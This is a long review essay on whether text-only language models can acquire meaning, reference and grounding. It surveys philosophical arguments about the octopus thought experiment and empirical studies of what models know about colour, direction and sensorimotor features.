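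One reason Bender and Koller give is that people constantly come up with new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This is a good objection to a learner that can only memorise, but even GPT-3 could explain most noun compounds that it was unlikely to have seen. Their other reason is the story itself, in which the octopus fails. It fails partly because it had only two people's small talk to learn from, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about ropes and bears. Bender and Koller's argument is meant to hold for any amount of text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story so that the islanders never notice the switch.

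In that version, the octopus's performance is no longer evidence that it lacks anything. Only the intuition remains that its messages would be meaningless even if they were perfect, and that intuition comes from the definition of meaning, not from any limit on learning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) similarly complains that this definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only in forms. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that an octopus is an odd stand-in for a language model, since a creature that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

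In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model learns from large collections of English text and photographs, with no information about which words go with which pictures. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They call this deliberately ridiculous test ridiculous because the model was never given a way to connect words with pictures. But networks trained separately on text and on images arrange many concepts in similar ways, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes this as evidence that text contains some implicit grounding. The text and photographs may therefore be more closely linked than Bender and Koller assume.

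### What a learner can get from assertions

The same question comes up for programming languages. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't run a program, because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. They mention the objection that programmers also write tests, which assert that a piece of code gives a certain result, and that a learner might work out from enough of these what the code does. They reply that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise tests, which would give it partial grounding.

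Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far assertions could take a learner that had unlimited access to them. In their setting, an expression *e* has a value in each context *κ* where it makes sense, and the context is simply the text on either side of it. The learner can't see the values. It can only put questions to an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly:

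assert(*e*, *e′* | *κ*) = 1 if *e* and *e′* have the same value in context *κ*, and 0 otherwise.

After a finite number of questions, the learner has to write down a representation of each expression, and then it loses access to the oracle. It has emulated the language if it can tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context that suits both. The learner doesn't know in advance which language in a family it faces, and one method has to work for all of them.

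Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can do this if the languages are strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense:

value(*e* | *κ*) = value(*e*) for every such *κ*.

In sums of whole numbers, for example, "2+6" has the value 8 both alone and before "+4". The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1, 2, 3, and checks with the oracle whether each one equals "2+6". The oracle answers no eight times and then yes to "8", the ninth string, so the learner records 9. It also records 9 for "5+3", but 5 for "2+2". These records show that the first two sums are equal and the third is different, and transparency guarantees that this holds in every context. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the string "2+6" itself.

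This success is rather limited. The 9 is a position on a list, and nothing connects it with eight apples. The learner has found out which expressions are equal, which is all that emulation requires. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the real world, an ungrounded system fails to understand it. They wanted to test the further claim that such a system couldn't even emulate understanding.

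Variables break transparency, because "x" can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. To show how much trouble this can cause, they built a family of languages from short programs like this one:

```
def leq(): return n < M
print(leq())
```

In each program, *n* is a number written in digits. *M* has a single hidden value throughout a language, which can be any whole number or infinity. The function `leq()` checks whether *n* is smaller than *M*. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that it can tell when they have the same value.

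Suppose that *M* is infinite and that the learner has asked about various values of *n* up to 1,000. The oracle has said each time that `leq()` equals `True`. But it would have given the same answers if *M* were 1,001:

| *n* | Is `leq()` equal to `True` if *M* is 1,001? | And if *M* is infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | yes | yes |
| 1,001 | no | yes |

The learner must therefore produce the same representations for both languages, and these will be wrong for one language when *n* is 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because some larger finite *M* will always fit the answers so far.

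The proof is sound, but it probably doesn't show a limit specific to text. A learner who could run the programs would do no better, since each run would only reveal the answer for one more value of *n*. Someone would still have to tell the learner *M*, which Merrill and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key. The result also depends on requiring the learner to make no mistakes across infinitely many contexts. If *n* never exceeds 1,000, the learner can learn all it needs to know about *M* in about ten questions, by halving the remaining range each time. Human speakers make mistakes, and the researchers suggest that a definition that tolerates some errors might be closer to understanding.

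They don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they suspect it is harder, because a word like "that" depends on surroundings the text may not mention. They also looked at text from many authors who disagree. An oracle might say yes if at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. Suppose the sentences are "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is safe". Ann thinks both are false. Bob may agree with her, or may think the bridge is safe but not open. The oracle says yes either way, because Ann gives both sentences the same truth value. No number of such questions could reveal whether nobody believes either sentence or somebody believes the bridge is safe. Web text also mixes the views of many authors, although it usually contains more clues about who believes what than this oracle would give.

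### Postage stamps made of glass

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that a word needs a referent to have a meaning. You can wonder about an aphid-sized accordion, or work out that a king of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio, even though neither exists.

Even words for ordinary objects seem to work this way. You would still recognise a postage stamp if it were made of clear glass, or larger than a house, or if intelligent ants used a scent as one. You can't have learned the word by encountering all these referents. All of them are things someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, and that role lets you find the right referent.

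Refuting the in-principle claim this way requires showing that role is enough for meaning and that models can learn the right roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill argue for the second point by treating text as a trace of the concepts that produced it. They draw a comparison with AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was never trained on zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Xu and colleagues later found stable relations among concepts in a text-trained model, which also supports the second point.

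A better objection to the claim that a word's role is enough to fix what it refers to is that the same network of roles can fit more than one set of things. Suppose a model has learned only which colour words are close to each other. That pattern might fit musical notes arranged in a circle as well as it fits the colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something besides the pattern must tie it to our world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines an elaborate artificial language in which no word has ever referred to anything. A model trained on it would probably predict it very well and produce convincing new sentences, but it's hard to believe that these would be about anything.

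Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for "coconut" but not for "justice". They agree that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut" because it doesn't know what one looks like, but they argue that it still has some of that role. People used the word "water" meaningfully before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and the discovery enriched a concept they already had. If that is right, the octopus's concept of a coconut differs from the islanders' only in being less rich. For some words, the octopus may lack nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that relations to other expressions fully capture the meaning of a logical word like "and", so a model could learn all of it from text.

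### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters but argue that it is much easier to achieve than sceptics suppose. They compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling over sand happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

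But suppose Luke's only information about Giuseppe Peano comes from one mistaken sentence in an article, which he repeats in a message. He has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. His message is still about Peano, because otherwise it wouldn't be false. He can refer to Peano because he learned the name from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano.

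The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that reference depends on things outside a speaker's head. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they are still wrong if they call an elm a beech, because they use the word "beech" for whatever experts use it for. In Putnam's best-known example, people on a distant planet use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Their word has the same role as ours but refers to a different liquid, because it has a different history.

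Mandelkern and Linzen think sceptics overlook this history when they say that a language model gets only form, because the forms it gets are ones that people have used to refer to things, just as Luke did. If a model that has read the same article produces the same false sentence, its lack of experience of Peano can't be what stops the name from referring to him, since Luke had no experience of him either.

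To defeat the in-principle claim, they would still have to show that the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they say openly that they haven't. Speakers may need to intend, if only implicitly as a small child does, to use a word as others do. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but models are a hard case. The philosopher Gary Ostertag, whom they mention, denies that models meet the condition. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom they also mention, think that models aren't members of our speech community but that their words refer anyway.

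A sceptic could also object that Luke is a poor analogy for a language model. He has had no contact with Peano, but he has had plenty with people, books and numbers, which may help him take up a new name. Mandelkern and Linzen partly answer this with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer, but they may say so because Izzy is human and seems to want to get out. Whether a language model has anything like his intentions is the point in dispute.

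Mandelkern and Linzen also address a slightly different question from Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the system's words refer to things in the world. Luke's message is about Peano even though Luke couldn't pick him out of a group photograph. A model's word "coconut" might likewise refer to coconuts even though the model couldn't find one. If so, the history of a text may fix what its words refer to, even though the pattern of words doesn't.

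### A job that a model can fail at

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for more than a history of use. They apply philosophical theories of how a brain state can be about something. According to these theories, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The state must also be able to misrepresent the thing, which smoke can't do. So a state represents something only if evolution or learning has given it the function of tracking that thing, because it can then fail at that function. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, and one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

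They think a language model can easily meet the condition about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only through others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A model also gets its information through others. The condition about a job is harder to meet. Training gives a model the job of predicting the next word, and it can do that job well by writing a falsehood if the original text contains one.

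Their solution is the later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers. Developers often tell these people to prefer truthful answers, so the model acquires the job of saying true things, and a false answer fails a standard that depends on the world. This doesn't require a body, and they argue that a body's experience wouldn't be sufficient either. If millions of people had implants from birth that recorded everything they saw, heard and did, a network trained to predict how these recordings continue would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But it would have the same problem as a model that predicts people's texts, because it would have learned by predicting what comes next in other people's recordings.

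For this to work, the feedback must give the model the function of producing correct answers, not just answers that please its judges. It may not do so, because a judge who believes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic will reward the wrong answer. One could say that the developers wanted truth and used the judges as an imperfect way to get it, but then the model's function seems to depend on what the developers intended.

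Even if the solution works, it doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, because their argument covers only models trained to predict text, and human judgments of truth are an extra signal. It does count against the view that the extra signal must come from images or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest a more direct challenge to Bender and Koller. A user can show a model the names of some colours with their numerical codes, then ask for the code of another colour. Success at this task depends on what the colour is like, even if the model was trained only on text. However, the user sets the task, and it lasts only as long as the prompt.

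### Borrowed names

Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a language model's words had meaning only because the model was trained on feedback. He considers feedback a relatively marginal addition, because predicting text is responsible for most of what makes these models impressive, and GPT-3 was impressive before anyone trained it on human judgments. This objection isn't very strong. If meaning depends on a model's history, the training that contributes most to its performance needn't be the training that determines what its states are about. Feedback is also less marginal now that many models learn partly by trial and error.

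Grindrod proposes asking what it takes to use a word meaningfully, rather than whether a model has meaningful mental states. Language differs from perception in that a speaker joins a system that already exists. The philosopher Gareth Evans described the use of a name as a practice with producers, who deal with the thing itself and can add information about it, and consumers, who only take up that information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can all use it to talk about him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Even early models could often identify the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as those of a person, a place and an organisation.

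He reaches a similar conclusion using Ruth Millikan's view that words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. On this view, a new use of a word is meaningful if that usefulness helps explain why the word was produced. Usefulness can't explain an ant's accidental writing, and it hardly explains the output of a program that always picks the word that most often follows the last one. A large language model has learned a great deal about when and why people use a word, so the word's usefulness is part of the reason the model produces it.

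Grindrod has to show that a speaker can use words meaningfully without intending anything by them on each occasion. Evans thought that speakers had to intend to take part in a practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement. Ambiguous names then become a problem, because something else has to settle which Barbara a sentence is about. He mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle it, but admits that the word "that" is harder. Philosophers who explain what it refers to without appealing to intentions usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what people can see, and text-only models have little or no access to any of these.

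A sceptic can accept most of this account and still feel vindicated, because consumers depend on producers. Grindrod agrees, and describes the sceptical answer as right in spirit if not in letter. His account describes the same second-hand grounding that sceptics complain about, but more favourably.

### Is the objection premature?

Other researchers think it is too early for a verdict. According to Xie and Alanwar, Ellie Pavlick, who helped to run the experiment with the mop stories, argued in 2023 that objections based on models' lack of grounding are premature until researchers have characterised the models' internal representations. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found it far from obvious that such models could ever come to understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

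Calling an objection premature doesn't show that it's wrong. To refute the in-principle claim, Pavlick would also need the premise that meaning depends at least partly on what is inside a model. Bender and Koller can answer that their argument is about the training data, so nothing found inside the model could affect it. But that answer depends on their premise that form carries too little signal. Researchers would have a reason to reject that premise if they found that a text-only model had learned something about the world that the premise implied it couldn't.

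### Grounding without a body

Some people accept that grounding is necessary but deny that it requires a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and something outside them, and embodiment as presence in physical space. Unlike some others, they don't count a simulated body as embodiment. They say that an intelligent agent needs motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience.

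They argue that prediction needs no grounding, and they cite a 2025 study in which language models passed the Turing test. The other three do need it. An agent can't prefer one outcome to another unless something outside its symbols makes that outcome better, and it can't learn causes unless it can act and see what happens. But it can do this in a digital environment. They imagine a language model whose task is to earn a certain amount of money on the internet. It writes small programs, offers them for sale, checks which ones bring in the most, and writes more like those. A human helper transfers the money and gets past the checks that keep bots out, but all the ideas come from the agent.

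The example is convincing about cause and effect. Such an agent would deal with refunds and passwords directly, much as a program that runs its own code deals with crashes. But the conclusion is about intelligence and has less bearing on word meaning. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That doesn't help with words like "lukewarm". Their argument also depends on their definitions, as they acknowledge, and on the assumption that grounding is what gives symbols meaning, so it can't settle whether text alone is enough.

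### Auditing a claim of grounding

Since people mean different things by grounding, a claim that a system has it is hard to check. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose that anyone making such a claim should first say what would count as getting a meaning right. An auditor might choose reference to objects, or correct inference, or proper use among people, and a system may pass on one and fail on another. The auditor then checks several things separately:

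| What the auditor checks | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Whether the mechanisms belong to the system, and whether it learned them itself | The researcher added the part that connects symbols to meanings |
| Whether single words have the right meanings | "West" sends the agent north |
| Whether combinations have the right meanings | The agent knows the words but gets the phrase wrong |
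| Whether a mechanism helps the system to succeed, and whether training kept it for that reason | Performance stays the same with the mechanism switched off |
| Whether meanings survive small disturbances | A slight change to the input changes the meaning a lot |
| Whether new combinations follow from their parts | The agent succeeds only with phrases it has practised |

They tested this on a simple agent in a grid world. The agent interpreted all six of its basic symbols accurately but failed on a combination they had kept out of its training. It would have succeeded if it had combined its own interpretations of the parts by the stated rule. The audit therefore showed that the fault was in how the agent combined symbols it could already interpret, which an ordinary test would have recorded only as a wrong answer.

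The audit's check on who supplied the mechanism matters for much of the research on text-only models, because researchers often train a small extra program to read colours or locations out of a model's embeddings. Under the audit's rules, that program is part of the measuring equipment, so its success doesn't show that the model itself connects its embeddings with colours or locations.

The check on why training kept a mechanism is the hardest to carry out, and it is close to the condition that Coelho Mollo and Millière place on a state's job. In both the grid world and a small trial with word embeddings, Quigley and Maynard found evidence that a mechanism helped the system succeed, but they couldn't confirm that this was why the system had it. They also say that a pass wouldn't explain how a system came to have meanings, or prove that the auditor's standard captures what the symbols mean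 to the system. The framework can therefore make claims of grounding more precise, but auditors who think meaning is reference will still run different audits from those who think it is conceptual role.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are factual. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Researchers can check this prediction, but only on models trained on nothing but text. It is also a factual question whether the relations among a model's concepts match those among a person's, and whether training for truthful answers produces states that track the truth.

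Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all these facts. Piantadosi and Hill could agree with Bender and Koller about everything the octopus can and can't do, and still disagree about whether its words mean anything. According to *The Singleton Fallacy*, text is obviously enough if "understanding" means structural knowledge, and obviously not enough if it means being able to act in the world. Luke's message raises another question of this kind about whether you know what a name means if you can use it to refer to someone but couldn't recognise them. The dispute about intentions is only partly factual. Researchers can investigate whether a model represents itself as following other people's usage, but they also have to decide whether that would count as an intention.

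The claim that nothing learned from text alone could count as meaning therefore needs a definition of meaning under which neither a word's role nor its history is enough. Bender and Koller start from such a definition but defend it only briefly. Most of these replies do not refute the weaker claim that "coconut" refers to coconuts only because someone once had contact with coconuts, and Grindrod's account depends on that claim. But it is a claim about the community that uses the word, and it doesn't require every speaker, or every model, to have seen a coconut.

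## What models trained only on text know about the physical world

Bender and Koller's argument depends on the premise that text carries too little information for a learner to work out what the text is about. Experiments can test part of that premise by checking what a model has learned about colours, sounds or directions that it has never perceived.

There is good reason to expect a model trained only on text to learn something about the physical world, because what writers see, hear and touch affects which words they put together. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, for example, that "red" may occur near "orange" more often than near "green", which would give a model some information about how similar the colours look. People also tend to mention neighbouring places together. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point to evidence that counts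 of which words occur together are enough to recover some properties of a geographical map.

### Green bananas

These traces are patchy because people seldom write down what everyone can see or already knows, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example: "people murder" is a likelier phrase than "people breathe", although people breathe far more often.

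People also tend not to mention an object's colour when it is the usual one. This is why "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, a sentence about the colour of most bananas, and the model ranked green first.

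They then ran a larger test using 521 objects, whose usual colours people had judged from a list of eleven. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had already found that language models did worse on objects with more reporting bias. The small models of the time did no better than a program that counted colour words in front of nouns. Liu and colleagues tried much larger ones, with and without five worked examples:

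| | Correct, all objects | Correct, objects with one usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from Google Books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 55.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-3, five examples | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters), no examples | 42.6% | 53.0% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters), five examples | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The large models did best on objects with one usual colour, such as bananas and carrots, where reporting bias should have hurt them most. Given five examples, bigger versions of PaLM also agreed more with people and slightly less with the book counts, so they can't have been merely repeating the most common word pairs. But the counts only include phrases like "yellow banana". They miss a sentence saying that the bananas had ripened to a bright yellow, so the large models may have used statements that the counting program couldn't find.

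Five examples raised PaLM's score by 22 points. They can't have taught it the colours of hundreds of other objects, but they probably showed it that the question was about each object's usual colour. The smallest GPT-3 model gained under 3 points, so it had probably learned much less about objects' colours in training.

In *The World of an Octopus*, training on images as well as text reduced the effect of reporting bias but didn't remove it. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found the same bias in 2.33 billion English captions, so the improvement didn't come from captions stating ordinary colours more often than other text does.

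Colour may be an easy case, though. Kamath and colleagues looked at what else caption writers leave out. Someone at a match posts "at the game today!" and doesn't mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. Few people give a number when "a group of cats" will do, and nobody lists what is absent from a picture. In a collection of two billion captions, they estimated that only 0.1% use words like "left of" to say where something is, whereas the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

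A model can reuse what it learns about "black" because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. But examples of "before a game" help little with "before an exam", because the two look nothing alike. On tests of position, counting, negation and time, open models trained on images and captions scored 54 points below people on average. More data and larger models didn't produce these skills, but asking caption writers to include the information they usually leave out helped. The models were well behind today's best, so the size of the gap is out of date. The explanation is less likely to be out of date, because people leave out the same things however many captions a developer collects.

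### Ratings, probes and distances

Researchers have three main ways to measure what a model has learned about the physical world. The simplest is to ask it for ratings, such as how strongly people experience "coffee" through smell on a scale from 0 to 5, and compare its ratings with people's. Close agreement shows that the model can report what people experience, but it may have learned to do this from sentences about the smell of coffee, or even from a published list of the ratings. People also rely partly on language when they rate words, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*.

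Another way is to train a probe, a small program that predicts a property such as colour from the model's embeddings. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain information about that property, but the model may never use it, and the probe may have learned part of the answer during its own training.

The third method, representational similarity analysis, compares distances. Suppose a person and a model rate three words for smell, taste and sight (the numbers are invented):

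| | Person: smell, taste, sight | Model: smell, taste, sight |
|---|---|---|
| pasta | 3, 5, 4 | 1, 4, 3 |
| noodles | 2, 5, 4 | 1, 3, 3 |
| roses | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 1, 5 |

Each set of ratings can be treated as a point in space. For the person, the distance from pasta to noodles is 1.0, from pasta to roses √(2² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 5.5, and from noodles to roses about 5.9. For the model, the same distances are 1.0, 4.7 and 4.1. Pasta and noodles are the closest pair in both cases, but roses are farthest from noodles in the person's ratings and from pasta in the model's. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances, which depends only on their order, is 0.5.

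Because this method compares only distances, the two sets of points don't need to have anything else in common. For example, one could come from ratings and the other from inside a network. But the method can't detect some serious mistakes. If the model's smell and taste ratings were swapped for every word, the distances between words would stay the same. The correlation would still be 0.5, even though the model would now rate roses as something people taste strongly and hardly smell.

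### Colours and compass points

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used both distances and probes to study colour words. They took data from 51 people who had each named 330 colour samples, and placed the samples in CIELAB, a colour space where the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look. They then tested whether BERT and two similar text-only models arranged the 18 most common colour words in the same way.

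The models' representations of colour words matched how the colours look to some extent, with a rank correlation between 0.25 and 0.33 at each model's best layer. Shuffling the colours made the match disappear. BERT placed "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and far from "olive" and "gray". Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Colour words that often appeared in fixed phrases matched less well, presumably because such phrases have less to do with how things look.

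The probes' results looked much stronger than the modest correlations between distances, but they are weaker evidence that the models had learned something about colour. The probes explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in colour than they did when the researchers shuffled the samples, but probes using simple word counts managed 70 to 72 points. The input for each sample was an average of the embeddings of the names people had given it, and neighbouring samples get nearly the same names. A probe could therefore place a new sample near others with a similar mixture of names, almost regardless of what the embeddings contained.

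Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1. A grid with the 1 in the top right corner, for example, was labelled "northeast". The model then had to name directions that were missing from the examples. In the colour version, it saw names paired with numerical colour codes, mainly for shades of red, and then had to name shades of blue.

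GPT-3 might have seen such codes on the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If someone points east and tells you it's north, you will conclude that south is where west really is. You will still understand how the directions are related, even though you have each one wrong. A model that has learned these relations should do as well in a rotated world as in the original, but badly in one where the labels are random.

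| GPT-3's first answer, for words left out of the examples | True world | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The scores are low, even though the marking was generous: "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When any of the model's top three answers could count as correct, the scores in the true world rose to 64%, 60% and 34%. GPT-2 models of various sizes mostly did about as well as guessing when naming directions. But GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memory of the real codes can't explain much of its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that GPT-3 had learned a representation of the structure of colour space and used it to place new colours.

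### Six senses on paper

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much can be learned from text about what people perceive. It compares this to explorers on a deserted planet trying to learn what its inhabitants saw and heard from a huge archive of text. The researchers gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three human ratings as examples, then asked them how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are.

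The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour. The correlations were 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound of different instruments. For pitch and consonants, the model's ratings matched people's as closely as people's matched each other's. The data for those two were new, so they can't have been in the models' training text. When the researchers mapped the models' ratings, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel. The pitches formed a spiral because the models, like Western listeners, rated notes an octave apart as especially similar.

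The three highest scores are for things that can be written as numbers. The models received colours as codes, and a model can detect that two codes are close without information about how the colours look. Similar arithmetic works for the volume of a tone. Octaves require more than this arithmetic, but GPT-4's explanations mention octaves and frequency ratios, which books on music discuss at length. The models did much worse on the sound of an oboe and the taste of quinine, which have no such convenient number.

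GPT-4 also reproduced a difference between languages. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue, and when asked in Russian, GPT-4 divided the colours roughly as Russian speakers do. In English, it overused "turquoise", choosing it as the main name for 46 colour samples, while people chose it for 15. Models can evidently learn a lot about the physical world from text, including things that blind people also learn from language, but they would do best on what people have measured and written down.

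### The 4,442 words

Colour and pitch are narrow domains. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,442 everyday words, from "flower" to "justice". It compares people's ratings of these words with ratings by four models. The researchers classed two of them, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, as text-only; the other two, GPT-4 and Gemini, had also trained on images. (The first author is Qihui Xu, whose team is different from the one that studied how text-trained models arrange concepts internally.)

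The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words for seven non-sensorimotor features, such as whether a thing is good or bad, how exciting it is and how easily one can picture it. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The models received nearly the same instructions as people. The original wording kept producing replies that the model had no body, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to ask about human beings in general. Each model rated the words four times.

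An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives detailed correlations with people for the two OpenAI models:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Median, non-sensorimotor features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median, sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

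Both models were better at judging whether people like flowers than how much people use their legs to interact with them. Google's models showed the same pattern.

People don't always agree about such things, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no sign that GPT-4 did worse on any of the seven non-sensorimotor features, on four of the six senses (sight, touch, taste and internal sensations), or on two of the five body parts. The other three models did worse on every sense and every body part.

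When Xu and colleagues compared distances between words, OpenAI's models did much worse on actions than on non-sensorimotor features, but only slightly worse on the senses. Google's models did much worse on both actions and the senses, with no significant difference between the two. The evidence that movement is especially hard for models therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

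The medians also make the division between the two kinds of feature look tidier than it is. The study classes how easily people can picture something as non-sensorimotor, but GPT-3.5 did as badly on this feature as on sight. It did quite well (0.71) on concreteness, which earlier research had grouped with ease of picturing. A model that didn't know which things are visible should do badly on both, so some of GPT-3.5's low scores may come from how it handled the rating task.

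### Did the images help?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 came from images. They measured how closely each of the 18 features was related to sight in people's ratings. This explained about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 had improved on each feature, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Touch improved along with sight, perhaps because you can often see what a thing would feel like.

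We would expect this pattern if images helped, but it could have other causes. Lee and colleagues give estimates of about 175 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 and 1.76 trillion for GPT-4. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 on more or better text, and hasn't said how the two models' training differed. Any of these differences could have helped most with the features where GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve, including sight and ease of picturing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same text, with and without images.

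Marjieh and colleagues compared similar models and drew the opposite conclusion, attributing GPT-4's improvement to richer text. Its advantage over the average of the older models was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. If images had caused the improvement, colour should have gained the most, and taste, which images can't convey, should have gained less. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can also process sound and video, on 3,611 words, and found that GPT-4o was no closer to people. But GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much per word of input, so it may well be a smaller model, and the addition of sound and video could have made up for its size.

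In a brief comparison in their 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, an openly available text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this to confirm that language models still struggle with sensory and motor features. It also suggests that a model can do as well as GPT-4 did without images.

### A gap in knowledge or in answering

Later work led by one of the same researchers raises the question of what the low ratings measure. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than the zero expected from random answers. So training on images doesn't guarantee humanlike ratings, even for sight.

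Further training on people's ratings of 2,358 words raised the correlation between the model's distances and people's from 0.19 to 0.72 when tested on another 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them still raised the correlation for actions from 0.11 to 0.35.

A model can't learn how much people use their mouths for shouting from a couple of thousand ratings that don't include the word "shouter", so it must already have had much of the relevant information and learned to express it as ratings. Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations, but another of their results fits this simpler explanation. When they trained the model on sensory information as questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved. If the training had given it a better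 idea of how things feel and sound, one would expect some benefit in either format.

Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because most words get a taste rating near zero, so a model has little to learn from. Since the model had trained on images, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the information came from text.

Newer models still differ from people in some respects. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 open and leading commercial models to repeat two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts. For abstract words, people mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers were consistently very different from people's. Yet the researchers found features related to sensation, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. As with the ratings, a model can contain information that is missing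 from its answers where a person would mention it.

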